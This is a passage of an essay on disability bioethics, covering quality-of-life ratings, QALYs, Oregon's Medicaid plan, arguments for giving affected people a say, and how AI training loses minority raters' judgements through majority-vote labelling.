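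Singer could accept all of this. He later wrote in *Twenty Questions* that Johnson had "a rich and full life" despite her condition. His claim is about a newborn's prospects, before anyone knows how the life will go, and we can infer little about those prospects from one good life. But Johnson's case does show how badly an observer can misread a scene like the one on the beach, which Singer had offered as evidence.

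In the evening Johnson spoke to a group of staff and students about assisted suicide. A philosophy professor told her that her objections seemed "essentially tactical" because they depended on present inequality, and asked her to assume there was none. "Why would we want to do that?" she replied. He said he wanted to get to the real basis of her position. She suddenly felt she was losing status in the room.

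In *Why Bioethics Needs a Disability Moral Psychology* (2016), the philosopher Joseph Stramondo presents a theory that fits this exchange. He argues that the two camps differ in what they notice about a moral problem and how they reason about it, and that this difference comes before any political disagreement. His main example is autonomy. In the standard textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, a choice is autonomous if the person understands it and nobody else controls it, and the typical threat is an overbearing doctor. Stramondo thinks disabled people are more likely to notice that a choice also requires options within reach.

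He cites David Rivlin, a Michigan man with quadriplegia who lived in a nursing home for several years before he asked to have his ventilator turned off in 1989. Rivlin had tried several times to live in the community and failed each time for lack of public money. Someone who asked only whether Rivlin understood his situation and whether anyone was pressuring him would have missed this.

Stramondo concludes that better arguments alone will not end the conflict, because people with social power set the standards by which bioethicists judge arguments. This makes his view hard to test, since he could attribute any rejection of it to power. The Rivlin case is more encouraging, because a reader of Beauchamp and Childress can see why the missing money matters as soon as someone mentions it. At least some of the conflict therefore seems to come from what bioethicists overlook, which testimony can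 correct.

### How disabled people and physicians rate the same lives

Johnson told her evening audience that the public, and physicians in particular, tend to underestimate disabled people's quality of life. Asch had cited *The Disability Paradox* (1999), by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, to support a similar claim. Albrecht and Devlieger conducted semi-structured interviews with 153 disabled people, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. The paradox is that outside observers would have expected few of them to do so. Both satisfied and dissatisfied interviewees explained their ratings in terms of a balance of body, mind and spirit and their relationships with other people.

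Some later writers have drawn more from this result than it supports. Almost half of the group did not call their quality of life good, and the study had no comparison group of non-disabled people. The result supports the modest claim in *Prenatal diagnosis and selective abortion* (Asch, 1999) that disability does not rule out a satisfying life, but it does not show that disabled people are as satisfied as anyone else.

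A more direct test compares professionals' expectations with patients' reports. In *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury*, Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues (1994) asked 233 emergency-care workers to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92% of people with such injuries said they were. Some of this 74-point gap may exist because people who had died or declined to take part were not counted, but a great many people would have to be missing to explain all of it.

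Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues (2021) surveyed 714 practising US physicians for *Physicians' Perceptions of People with Disability and Their Health Care*. Of these, 82.4% thought people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than non-disabled people, and only 40.7% were very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care. Reynolds and Wieseler, in *Disability Bioethics*, say that the physicians' view of quality of life directly conflicts with decades of research in which disabled people report a quality of life similar to that of non-disabled people.

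That goes further than the evidence allows. *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2007) used two large surveys, one German and one British, that followed the same people year after year, to compare their answers before and after they became disabled. Their happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little in the following years. If physicians meant only that disabled people are less satisfied on average, these surveys support that view.

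Other researchers found no such difference. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, gave 49 patients on kidney dialysis and 49 healthy people handheld computers that prompted them to record their mood at intervals for a week. The patients were about as happy as the healthy group, who had expected dialysis to make people much less happy. The method's advantage is that nobody had to judge their life as a whole, but the sample was small and the sickest patients probably did not volunteer.

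*Explaining the Disability Paradox*, a larger and newer study by Bernd Fellinghauer and colleagues (2012), bears on the social model. It analysed a Swiss health survey of 18,760 people and found that impairment was linked to how healthy people felt only indirectly, through their personal and social circumstances and through limits on what they could do. Money is one such circumstance. According to a report cited in *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education*, 26% of disabled Americans live below the poverty line, compared with 11% of other Americans. A survey taken at one time cannot establish cause and effect, but the Swiss result suggests that the drop Lucas found need not come from impairment alone.

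Together, these studies give good evidence that outsiders expect life with a disability to be much worse than disabled people say it is. But whether disabled people are on average as satisfied as others depends on the condition, the measure and the way people live.

### How a QALY calculation ranks two patients

These ratings affect treatment through the health scores used in QALYs. In the time trade-off, a common method for finding these scores, an interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in another state, such as having paralysed legs. Someone who answers "six" gives that state a score of 0.6. Researchers average many such answers.

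Suppose Anna and Ben will both die without treatment, and the hospital can treat only one of them. If treated, Anna, who has no disability, would live ten more years. Ben, whose legs are paralysed, would live twelve more and remain paralysed.

| | Years gained | QALYs if the public scores paralysis at 0.6 | QALYs if people with paralysis score it at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 10 × 1.0 = 10 | 10 × 1.0 = 10 |
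| Ben | 12 | 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 | 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 |

With the public's score, the hospital treats Anna. With the score from people who live with paralysis, it treats Ben. Nothing about either patient has changed. (Health agencies mostly use QALYs to compare treatments for large groups, and usually divide by cost, but the multiplication is the same.)

Many agencies use the public's scores. In England, patients usually describe their own health, and a formula based on the general public's valuations turns the description into a number. Defenders say that the public pays for the service and that anyone may need care one day. They add that patients have a stake in the result.

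It is unclear how much it matters in practice whether patients or the public score quality of life. *Whose Quality of Life?* (Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson, 2003) cites a study in which the public scored life on dialysis at 0.39 and dialysis patients scored it at 0.56. But when Mirjam Dolders and colleagues pooled studies of many conditions in 2006, they found no significant difference between patients and the public. Yvette Peeters and Anne Stiggelbout did another pooled analysis in 2010 and found that patients gave higher scores. The gap may be large for a few conditions and small for many others.

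Using disabled people's own, higher scores would help Ben if he needed life-saving treatment, but it would also weaken the case for funding a cure if he wanted one. If life with paralysis scores 0.6, a treatment that restores walking for ten years is worth 4 QALYs. At 0.9, the same treatment is worth only 1, and a health service has much less reason to pay for it.

### Oregon's plan and the federal rules

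Oregon tried to use public ratings of this kind in its Medicaid programme, which pays for poor people's health care. The state wanted to cover more people by covering fewer treatments. Officials telephoned about 1,000 residents and asked them to rate how bad various symptoms and limitations would be, then used the ratings to help rank 709 pairs of conditions and treatments. Commissioners moved many items up or down by hand. The state proposed to pay only for those above a cutoff.

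The plan needed federal permission. In August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, refused it, saying the plan would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. His department objected that the survey quantified stereotypes about disability, and that the plan valued a disabled person's life less than a nondisabled person's. Oregon removed the quality-of-life ratings, and the Clinton administration approved a revised plan in March 1993.

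The refusal gave disabled people's objection real force, although a federal official made the decision by applying a statute. It also delayed coverage for poor, uninsured Oregonians, some of them disabled, so they had a claim to object as well as the people who stood to lose from the plan.

Congress has since restricted such measures. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal programme for older and some disabled people, from using QALYs or similar measures that discount a life because of disability as a threshold for coverage or payment. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 forbids Medicare's drug-price negotiators to use research in a way that treats extending a disabled person's life as less valuable. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that prohibits any organisation receiving its funds from denying or limiting care on the basis of a measure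 that discounts the value of extending life because of disability.

The 2024 rule does not ban QALYs by name, and it allows improvements in quality of life to count. One approach is to give every added year of life the same value, whoever lives it, and count gains in quality separately. Ben's twelve years would then take priority over Anna's ten, and a treatment that restored walking would keep its full value.

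Rules about formulas do not apply to a doctor who makes the same judgement without one. Reynolds and Wieseler retell a case that National Public Radio reported in December 2020. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a woman with intellectual disabilities went to a hospital in Pendleton, Oregon, and needed a ventilator. Her physician refused to provide one, citing her "low quality of life", and asked her to sign a form that would let the hospital deny her further care. After threats of lawsuits, she moved to another hospital, which treated her, and she recovered.

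### Are disabled people's reports adaptive preferences?

An obvious objection to relying on what disabled people say about their own lives is that people with few options may lower their expectations until they are content. Philosophers call the result an *adaptive preference*. The worry is serious in other settings. A woman whose family never let her go to school may say that she doesn't want an education, and few people would take this as proof that she is better off without one.

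Some theories of a good life make the objection stronger. Martha Nussbaum, whom Asch quotes, has held that a life lacking any one of a list of central capabilities falls short of a good human life, whatever else it contains. Someone with this view can accept every survey result and still say that the contented respondents lack something a good life requires.

Asch found the charge of sour grapes ludicrous when people made it about those born with a disability. They have heard all their lives what they lack, often in tones of pity, and they live among others who enjoy it. This is a good reply to the claim that they don't know what they are missing, but someone can know about an option and still have adjusted to its absence.

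Elizabeth Barnes (2009), in *Disability and Adaptive Preference*, argues that it is circular to dismiss disabled people's contentment as an adaptive preference. Observers who call a preference adaptive mean that the person has settled for something bad, not merely that the preference was formed under limits, as everyone's are. So they must already have decided that disability is bad before they can discount the people who say it isn't. A majority that thought badly of gay people could dismiss their contentment by the same reasoning. In *The Minority Body* (2016), Barnes defends the view that a physical disability is a "mere difference", which may make some things harder and others better but does not by itself make a person worse off.

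Her argument removes a bad reason for ignoring testimony, but it does not show that the testimony is correct. In *Misremembering Colostomies?*, Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) questioned patients who lived with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, and former patients whose surgeons had reversed it. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did. Ignorance can hardly explain their lower ratings, since they had lived with one themselves. Perhaps current patients had adjusted their standards, or perhaps the former patients remembered the experience as worse than it was, as the title suggests. We cannot tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

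Stramondo returned to the subject in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* (2021), where he objects to how both sides use the charge of adaptive preference. Mainstream bioethicists use it to discount disabled people who say their lives are good, and disability scholars sometimes use it to discount those who say their lives are bad, arguing that oppression has shaped their judgement. The second use is a problem for anyone who defends disabled people's authority over their own lives, because it means trusting their testimony only when they say their lives are good.

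It would be fairer to test all preferences the same way, by checking whether they change when people get new options. In a case like Rivlin's, this would mean offering the person the money to live outside the nursing home and then seeing what they want. When people say they are content, researchers could check whether they still are after meeting others with more choices, or after a treatment becomes available. Few of the studies in this debate ran any test like these.

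These findings also reveal little about people born with a condition, who were Asch's starting point and whose lives prospective parents try to picture after a prenatal test. Lucas could measure a fall in happiness because he followed people who became disabled as adults. People born with a condition have no earlier level of happiness for comparison.

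## Why should being affected by a decision earn someone a say in it?

"Nothing about us without us" is probably the best-known slogan of the disability-rights movement. The American activist James Charlton heard it from two leaders of the South African movement and made it the title of a book in 1998. A United Nations treaty now requires governments to consult disabled people on policies that concern them.

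A chapter with the same title, *Nothing about us without us* (2018), in a volume on bioethics in Israel, finds two demands in the slogan. The individual demand is that disabled people make the decisions about their own lives. The collective demand is that disabled people as a group take part in public deliberation at every level, including legislation and the committees that advise on policy.

Few people today would openly reject the individual demand, although Virginia did when it sterilised Carrie Buck. The collective demand is harder to defend, because a policy on ventilators or prenatal tests also governs people outside the group, who may want something else. The two demands can conflict. Disabled people may claim a say in how a country runs prenatal screening, but a pregnant woman's claim to decide about her own pregnancy limits what any group may decide for her, and Asch accepted that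 limit.

Philosophers have offered at least four arguments for the collective demand, and they support different strengths of standing.

### What affected people know

John Dewey, the American pragmatist, wrote in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to mend it. The argument from knowledge has two premises: deciding well requires evidence about how a policy will affect people's lives, and the people affected have some evidence that the decision-makers lack. The decision-makers should therefore ask them and give weight to their answers. The surveys in which emergency workers badly underestimated the quality of life with a spinal injury are good evidence for the second premise.

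Feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed a more ambitious version called *standpoint theory*, which holds that people at the bottom of a hierarchy can often see how it works better than people at the top. A domestic servant has to learn her employer's habits to keep her job, while the employer can remain ignorant of hers. Standpoint theorists usually add that people reach this insight by comparing their experiences and working out what they have in common, not just by belonging to a group. Officials who interview a few isolated patients may therefore miss it.

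Evidence is of little use to someone nobody believes. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker describes *testimonial injustice*, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the kind of person she is. Willie Mallory's examination fits this description because the doctor set her answers aside and wrote what a probation officer told him to. Fricker also describes people who cannot explain a wrong because their society has no concept for it, as happened to women before "sexual harassment" had a name.

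The argument supports treating what affected people say as evidence, and nothing stronger. If a good survey could supply the same evidence, the argument would give no reason to give them a vote as well. Dewey's shoemaker is also still needed, because the person whose foot hurts may be wrong about the cause and may not know what a better shoe would cost other customers.

Having a stake in a decision can inform people's testimony, but it can also distort it. In April 2016 dozens of patients and relatives urged advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration to back eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy whose main trial had enrolled twelve boys. Parents said they had seen their sons keep their strength. They were better placed than anyone to notice this, but they had the strongest reason to want it to be true. The advisers narrowly voted against the drug, and the agency approved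 it anyway. A controlled trial can separate what parents observe from what they hope for, but few moral questions can be tested this way.

### How people who profit from a practice judge it

Experts and officials have interests too. According to the argument from correction, people who benefit from a practice tend to judge it too favourably, and their power shields them from criticism. The people harmed by the practice have the motive and the experience to challenge that judgement, so the error is more likely to come to light if they can take part in the debate.

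Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, develops this argument using the history of slavery. In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), she finds that traditional moral arguments, including the Golden Rule, did little to overcome biases rooted in racism and inequality. Richard Furman, a Baptist minister in South Carolina, accepted the rule but still defended slavery. In 1822 he argued that a father may want his son to obey him without being obliged to obey his son, but in applying the rule this way he assumed the hierarchy it was supposed to test.

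Anderson's alternative is for people to test moral principles by living under them. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) applies this to Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, which all had to work out what "free labour" meant once slavery ended. She argues that systematic bias is more likely to be corrected when everyone affected can help design these tests and interpret the results. In most of its Caribbean colonies, Britain at first made freed people continue working for their former owners without wages, as "apprentices". Planters could call this freedom, but the apprentices disagreed, and their resistance helped end the system in 1838, two years early.

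The argument also offers a way to doubt a consensus without already knowing the right answer. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) asks how anyone can call a change of norms progress without assuming that the new norms are better. She answers by examining how people changed their minds. If they did so through discovery or by reducing bias, there is reason to trust the result. One can examine an expert consensus in the same way, by asking whether the people it burdens had any chance to contest it while it was forming. In 1924, even someone who knew no genetics could have seen that the inmates of the Virginia Colony had no such chance.

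In *Making Space for Justice*, Michele Moody-Adams argues that social movements, from abolitionism to Black Lives Matter, are sources of moral inquiry as well as political action.

However, the history of slavery supports the argument less than it first appears to. The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that enslaved people attacked slavery from time to time in many civilisations, but that no lasting moral campaign against it existed before the British movement of the 1700s. For thousands of years, then, challenges from the people harmed were not enough to produce one. Anderson's defenders can reply that these people had no standing, so nobody in power had to answer them. A sceptic can say that the decisive change came among people who were never enslaved. The historical record cannot settle this disagreement, because no slave society let enslaved people vote on slavery.

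If the argument works, it justifies more than treating affected people's testimony as evidence. A biased person will judge that testimony with the same bias, as the commission did with Willie Mallory. The people harmed therefore need some power that does not depend on persuading that person, such as votes, seats on the deciding body or the ability to force a second review. The argument does not show that they need a veto, since they may have biases of their own.

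### Who has a right to take part

Both of these arguments treat standing as a means to better decisions. The argument from legitimacy would apply even if the affected people had nothing to teach anyone. People are entitled to run their own lives, and a collective decision that reshapes a person's life takes away some of that control. When the decision has to be collective, the only way to return that control is to give the person a share in making the decision.

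Political theorists call the resulting rule the *all-affected principle*. In *The All-Affected Principle*, their introduction to a collection of essays, Fung and Gray (2024) define it as the rule that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, and trace it back to a maxim in Justinian's legal code. They count many things as influence, including a vote, a chance to speak at a council meeting, and a legal duty on officials to review how a decision affects people's interests. Anna Stilz, a critic of the principle, thinks the weaker forms are not really democratic. She writes in *Self Determination and the All Affected Principle* that a benevolent monarch might consider his subjects' interests and hear their case while leaving them without any power. If legitimacy is the reason for standing, she seems right, since Carrie Buck had a hearing and nobody would say that she helped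 decide the outcome.

The principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what is decided, as Robert Goodin (2007) points out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. Suppose a health service must cut its budget. Closing dialysis units would affect kidney patients, while closing maternity wards would affect pregnant women, so the service cannot know whom to include until it has decided what to do. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome would affect. But someone also has to choose which outcomes are on the agenda, and almost anything could be. Goodin concludes that the ideal would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere", which he accepts is impossible.

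Many theorists prefer the *all-subjected principle*, which looks tidier because it gives a say only to the people a law binds, but it leaves out people with a good claim. Goodin notes that a country's fishing quota binds only its own fishermen but changes the catch for everyone who fishes the same waters. Gustaf Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear plant built just across the water from Copenhagen. Danes had almost no democratic influence over it, though they would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. The all-subjected principle also may not be narrower than a principle based on being affected. Anyone who went to South Africa and broke its laws could be prosecuted there, so on a natural reading the whole world is already subject to South African law. Arrhenius suggests treating subjection as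 one way of being affected, rather than as a rival principle.

In medicine, it matters whether a say goes to the people a decision binds or to everyone it affects. A rule that bars a health service from paying for a treatment binds the service's staff, but the patient goes without the treatment. Similarly, the rules a developer writes for an AI system don't legally bind the people the system gives advice about. For decisions like these, the all-affected principle is more useful, provided that someone can say which effects count.

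Not every effect of a decision can earn someone a say in it. Arrhenius imagines a person so disgusted by his neighbour's reading or sex life that his well-being suffers, but who still shouldn't have any power over it. Robert Nozick had already made the same point with a woman whom four men want to marry. All four care a great deal about her answer, but none has a right to take part in the decision. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, his chapter in Fung and Gray's collection, Mark Warren responds to such cases by counting only effects on a person's ability to develop and to govern their own life. On this test, the rejected suitors have no claim, and neither do disabled people who are hurt by what a stranger's abortion seems to imply about them. Disabled people still have a claim to a say in the public programme around her decision, for instance in what its counsellors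 tell patients.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* observes that the principle can exclude people as well as include them. Applied strictly, it would have kept Harry Laughlin out of Virginia's decision, which sounds attractive, but it might also have excluded Dr Morgan and Justice Butler, who opposed sterilisation though they were not at risk of it.

Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that the more a decision affects someone, the more their vote should count. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to one person, who favours it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. If votes are equal, all three proposals fail and everyone loses on the issue they care about most, but if votes are proportional to stakes, all three pass.

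In the invented hospital case, if each of the ninety non-disabled people has a stake of 0.1 in favour of Rule A and each of the ten disabled people has a stake of 0.5 in favour of Rule B, the stakes total (90 × 0.1) + (10 × 0.5) = 14. The disabled people then hold 5/14 of the votes, or about 36%, compared with 10% under equal voting, but Rule A still wins. To change the result, each disabled person's stake would have to exceed 0.9, nine times that of each non-disabled person. Proportional voting therefore protects a small group only when its members stand to lose far more than everyone else.

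Weighting votes by people's stakes also faces practical objections. Goodin, also in Fung and Gray's collection, warns that people would exaggerate their stakes if officials simply asked about them. Rich people might also collect votes through investments everywhere. Angell and Huseby answer that a poor community's interest in keeping its way of life can outweigh a billionaire's interest in one more profitable project, though they concede that some rich people would have more influence than some poor ones. Warren doubts that any public would accept unequal votes, because people treat an equal vote as recognition of equal worth. He would keep votes equal and give the most affected people additional channels, as parents have in a parent–teacher association.

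So legitimacy supports giving the group a real share of power, usually a vote, but the group can still be outvoted. According to Fung and Gray, Stilz makes the same criticism, noting that a minority such as the Navajo may not have enough votes to defend its interests, however fairly the majority includes it.

### What a policy's victims could reasonably reject

The argument from justification protects people whom a majority can outvote. It comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, Scanlon compares the strongest individual objection to it with the strongest individual objection to the alternatives. He does not add up small objections from many people.

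His best-known example is Jones, who has an accident in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. Jones is receiving painful electric shocks, and nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes, which would disappoint millions of viewers. Since no single viewer's disappointment comes close to Jones's pain, the station must stop the broadcast, however many people are watching.

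The argument is that a policy is permissible only if it can be justified to each person who bears its burden. The total benefit doesn't justify the policy to the person who loses most, because that person could still ask why many small gains should outweigh their large loss. Everyone who bears a burden therefore has a claim to a justification.

Scanlon's test, which compares burdens person by person, helps to separate *Buck v. Bell* from the vaccination case on which the Supreme Court relied, because the objection to vaccination can fail under it without Buck's failing too. A man who refuses vaccination faces a brief procedure with a small risk, while somebody he infects may die of smallpox. Carrie Buck faced the permanent loss of any chance of another child, while each Virginian bore a tiny share of the cost of public institutions. Even if Laughlin had been right about heredity, no single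 taxpayer's complaint would have been nearly as strong as hers.

The weakness of the argument is that it doesn't require anyone to consult the people affected. Scanlon asks what people *could* reasonably reject, given the kind of position they are in, and an official could work through that question alone. A kind and well-informed official might do it well. To get from owing people a justification to owing them a say, one has to add the earlier point that outsiders often misjudge what a burden is like, and that people with an interest in imposing it misjudge it most.

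With that addition, the argument supports something close to a veto, but one that depends on the complaint and not simply on who makes it. A group could not block a policy just by disliking it, but it could demand reasons and then appeal to a body that is independent of the policymakers and can strike the policy down. Joseph Carens reaches a compatible conclusion about migration in Fung and Gray's collection, arguing that "some options should be off the table" regardless of who takes part, and that consent does not always make them acceptable, because desperate people will agree to almost anything. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, similarly thinks that a democracy could ideally let anyone vote but should always limit what they may vote about.

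### The slaveholders' stake

Few people had more at stake in abolition than slaveholders, many of whom had most of their wealth in the people they owned. If being affected by a decision earns someone a say in it, slaveholders had a strong claim to a say in abolition, and if votes should match stakes, they had a claim to a very large say. This problem arose in practice in 1833, when Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire and voted £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

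In a note on such cases, Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable version of the principle includes a moral filter, which removes offensive interests such as an interest in harming others. The assumption is plausible, but much depends on the filter, and someone has to decide which interests it removes. A eugenicist could have filtered out Carrie Buck's interest in having children by describing it as an interest in harming the next generation.

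A more informative reply is that losing a privilege that depended on dominating someone else does not create the same claim as being harmed by domination. Abolition took away slaveholders' control over other people's bodies and labour, while slavery took away enslaved people's control over their own. The difference is clear if we consider what each would have had if slavery had never existed. The slaveholder would have had his own labour and whatever he could buy from willing sellers, which is roughly what abolition left him with. The enslaved person would have had the freedom that slavery took from her.

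The test relies on moral assumptions, because the slaveholder will say that his property was legitimate and that abolition harmed him. But he must then justify to the person he owned the claim that one person may own another. This reply works best alongside Scanlon's requirement, which puts the burden of justification on the slaveholder.

The distinction between losing a privilege and suffering a harm works less well in ordinary policy disputes. When a hospital switches from Rule A to Rule B, some non-disabled patients lose their place in the queue. Any who die for lack of treatment have been harmed, even if the place their health score gave them was a privilege. Some disabled patients have the same complaint, so the distinction cannot settle which group should have priority. It can only rule out one reason for preferring the non-disabled patients, that their lives are worth more.

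The slaveholder objection therefore counts most against the idea that stakes alone should determine the size of a person's vote, and little against a universal right to be heard. Slaveholders could get a hearing without such a right, and they knew things legislators needed to know, for example about debts and harvests. Anderson also requires that *all* affected parties take part.

### When to defer to moral experts

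The opposing case is that some people know more about morality than others. *A plea for moral deference* (Sreenivasan, 2015) argues that even if everyone has the same capacity to work out what is right, people have not all developed it equally, just as children have not yet learned what their parents have. Sreenivasan imagines a man who is unsure whether generosity requires him to pay for a poor cousin's hotel room. He sees nothing wrong with the man asking a friend he knows to be a reliable judge of generosity, and doing what she says. If that is reasonable for one person, a hospital or legislature whose members know they can't judge a moral question well could reasonably defer to ethicists.

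Most philosophers who write about moral deference are more uneasy. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as a map app gives directions, something language models have since made more feasible. Relying on it seems wrong to him in a way that relying on the map does not, even if its answers are always true. He still thinks people should defer in some cases, such as emergencies in which doing nothing would have dire consequences.

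He also distinguishes several kinds of deference, which is useful for policy. Relying on an expert for facts that bear on a moral question, such as whether an animal can suffer, seems unproblematic. Asking a priest to work out what your own values imply when they conflict is somewhat more troubling, especially if you cannot see how the priest reached the answer. The most troubling case is adopting a new value because an expert holds it.

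Expert opinion on disability has often mixed facts with values. A physician who predicts that a patient will survive for twelve years is making a factual claim. The claim that those years are worth 0.6 of anyone else's is partly a value judgment, though the number makes it look like a measurement. Eugenicists also mixed the two when they moved from a claim about inheritance to a claim about who should have children. People who thought they were deferring to eugenicists about biology were also adopting their view of which lives were worth having.

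A standard objection to deference is that only a person who already knows the right answers can check an expert's record. Howell replies that people can test an adviser on questions they judge well and then trust the adviser on others, and that they defer to scientists whose record they could never check themselves. This reply gives less support to deference to physicians, because part of their record can be checked. Their estimates of life with a disability are what one would test before trusting them further, and those estimates have often been poor. Mintz-Woo's doubt about whether anyone can reliably identify strong moral experts also remains.

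Sreenivasan's argument implies that if deference goes to whoever has learned most, it will sometimes go to the affected group, which defenders of expert authority may not welcome. He lists differences in the quality and quantity of experience among the causes of unequal moral learning, and Gina and her friend presumably differ largely in experience. On questions about dependence, say, or the point at which help becomes control, a person who has relied on a personal assistant for forty years may have learned more than a professor of ethics.

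Even a genuine expert may lack the right to decide for others. The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to assume that knowing best gives someone authority over other people. Someone who privately chooses to defer, as in asking Gina, is free to stop. But a patient whose hospital defers to its ethics committee did not choose the committee and remains subject to it even if they doubt its judgment.

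The case for deferring to experts is still strong where the dispute is about facts, as it largely was over smallpox vaccine, and where experts are applying values that the affected people share. It is stronger still if those people had a fair chance to challenge the experts and the consensus held up. Defenders of standing also need to answer Steingrüber and Baum, who ask for evidence that a more public procedure would be less biased than the experts. Where there is no time to consult, doctors may have to act on their own judgement, as many did in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. But a hospital that writes its triage rules in advance usually has months to ask disabled patients what is wrong with the rules.

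## Whose judgements are lost when AI systems are trained, and does extra weight restore them?

AI developers already consult large numbers of people. Besides comparing answers for RLHF, raters (also called annotators) mark comments as offensive or harmless and chatbots' answers as safe or unsafe. Models learn to make similar judgements. Some raters are disabled, and how much their judgements influence a model depends largely on how developers combine several people's judgements of the same item into a single label.

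### How a majority vote discards a group's view

A majority vote usually decides the label. If three of five raters find a comment harmless, its label is "harmless", and the training data leaves out the two objections. This works well when the question has a clear answer, such as whether a photograph shows a cat, because a rater who disagrees with the rest was probably not paying attention.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, argued that majority voting works badly for questions such as what counts as hate speech, where people often have reasons for disagreeing. They cite research in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with ordinary crowd workers. In another study, raters from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and reached different verdicts from graduate students. Few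 people with that kind of experience work on general rating platforms, so the majority outvotes them whenever their experience leads them to a different answer.

When a majority vote decides each label, a model can learn almost nothing of an objection that every member of a minority shares. As an invented example, suppose one rater in ten is disabled, five randomly chosen raters judge each comment, and every disabled rater objects to a kind of remark that nobody else minds. No disabled rater would see about 59% of these remarks. The label would reflect the disabled raters' view only if at least three of the five were disabled, which would happen for fewer than 1% of the remarks. Hiring more raters for each comment would make a disabled majority even rarer.

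Mostafazadeh Davani and her co-authors proposed keeping each rater's judgements separate during training. Their model has a shared core and a separate output for each rater, so it predicts how each of them would judge a new sentence. On seven tasks, it did as well as or better than models trained on majority labels. But the tests measured how well it predicted the majority's judgement, so the researchers combined the separate predictions by majority vote. Keeping a minority's judgements in the data makes it possible to use them later, but someone still has to decide to do so.

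### What two studies of 2026 found

A rater may disagree with the majority because of carelessness, unclear instructions or different values, and a majority vote treats all of these alike. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They used the DICES dataset, in which 123 people each judged the safety of a chatbot's replies in 350 conversations. For each person, they fitted a small model made of readable rules. One such rule marks a reply unsafe if the user presents a false claim as true and the chatbot changes the subject. The researchers could then compare one person's rules with another's.

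Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without challenging the user, and the instructions were unclear about whether that was good enough.

Safety ratings also differed by age and education. When a user argued that the Earth was flat, the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. When the chatbot suggested tea for a cough in another conversation, raters with college degrees marked the reply as unsafe, and raters with a high-school education or less marked it as safe.

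Oesterling and colleagues then compared each group's rules with rules fitted to the overall majority. For most groups, some rules picked out replies that the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. A model trained on the majority's labels would not learn about those objections. The method found proportionally less of this disagreement for women, white raters, Generation Z and college graduates. Each was the largest group in its category, and the majority's labels already reflected its views. The researchers do not claim that anyone's identity causes their views. They set each group's position by majority vote among its members, so the views of a minority within a minority are lost here too.

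Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested whether such choices change how a finished model behaves. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. People who rated the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

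The researchers then trained copies of seven fairly small models on different groups' ratings. Copies trained on women's ratings were less toxic than copies trained on men's, and copies trained on White or liberal participants' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than copies trained on Black or conservative participants' ratings. These differences were only about three to five percentage points. The method of handling disagreement had a larger effect:

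| How the developers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity compared with no extra training |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Used one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting, which did little better than using a single rater. Some of that advantage may come from having more ratings to train on, but averaging did nearly as well as keeping them all, even though it also leaves only one rating per answer. Unlike a majority vote, an average moves when one person objects strongly. The unanimous ratings probably did badly because there were so few of them.

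These results do not show that the better methods represented minorities more faithfully. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the outputs. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it applied one standard of toxicity and emotional awareness to everyone. If its standard of emotional awareness were closer to that of White participants, copies trained on their ratings would score higher for that reason alone. Neither study compared disabled and non-disabled raters, so evidence on what happens to disabled people's judgements has to come from other research.

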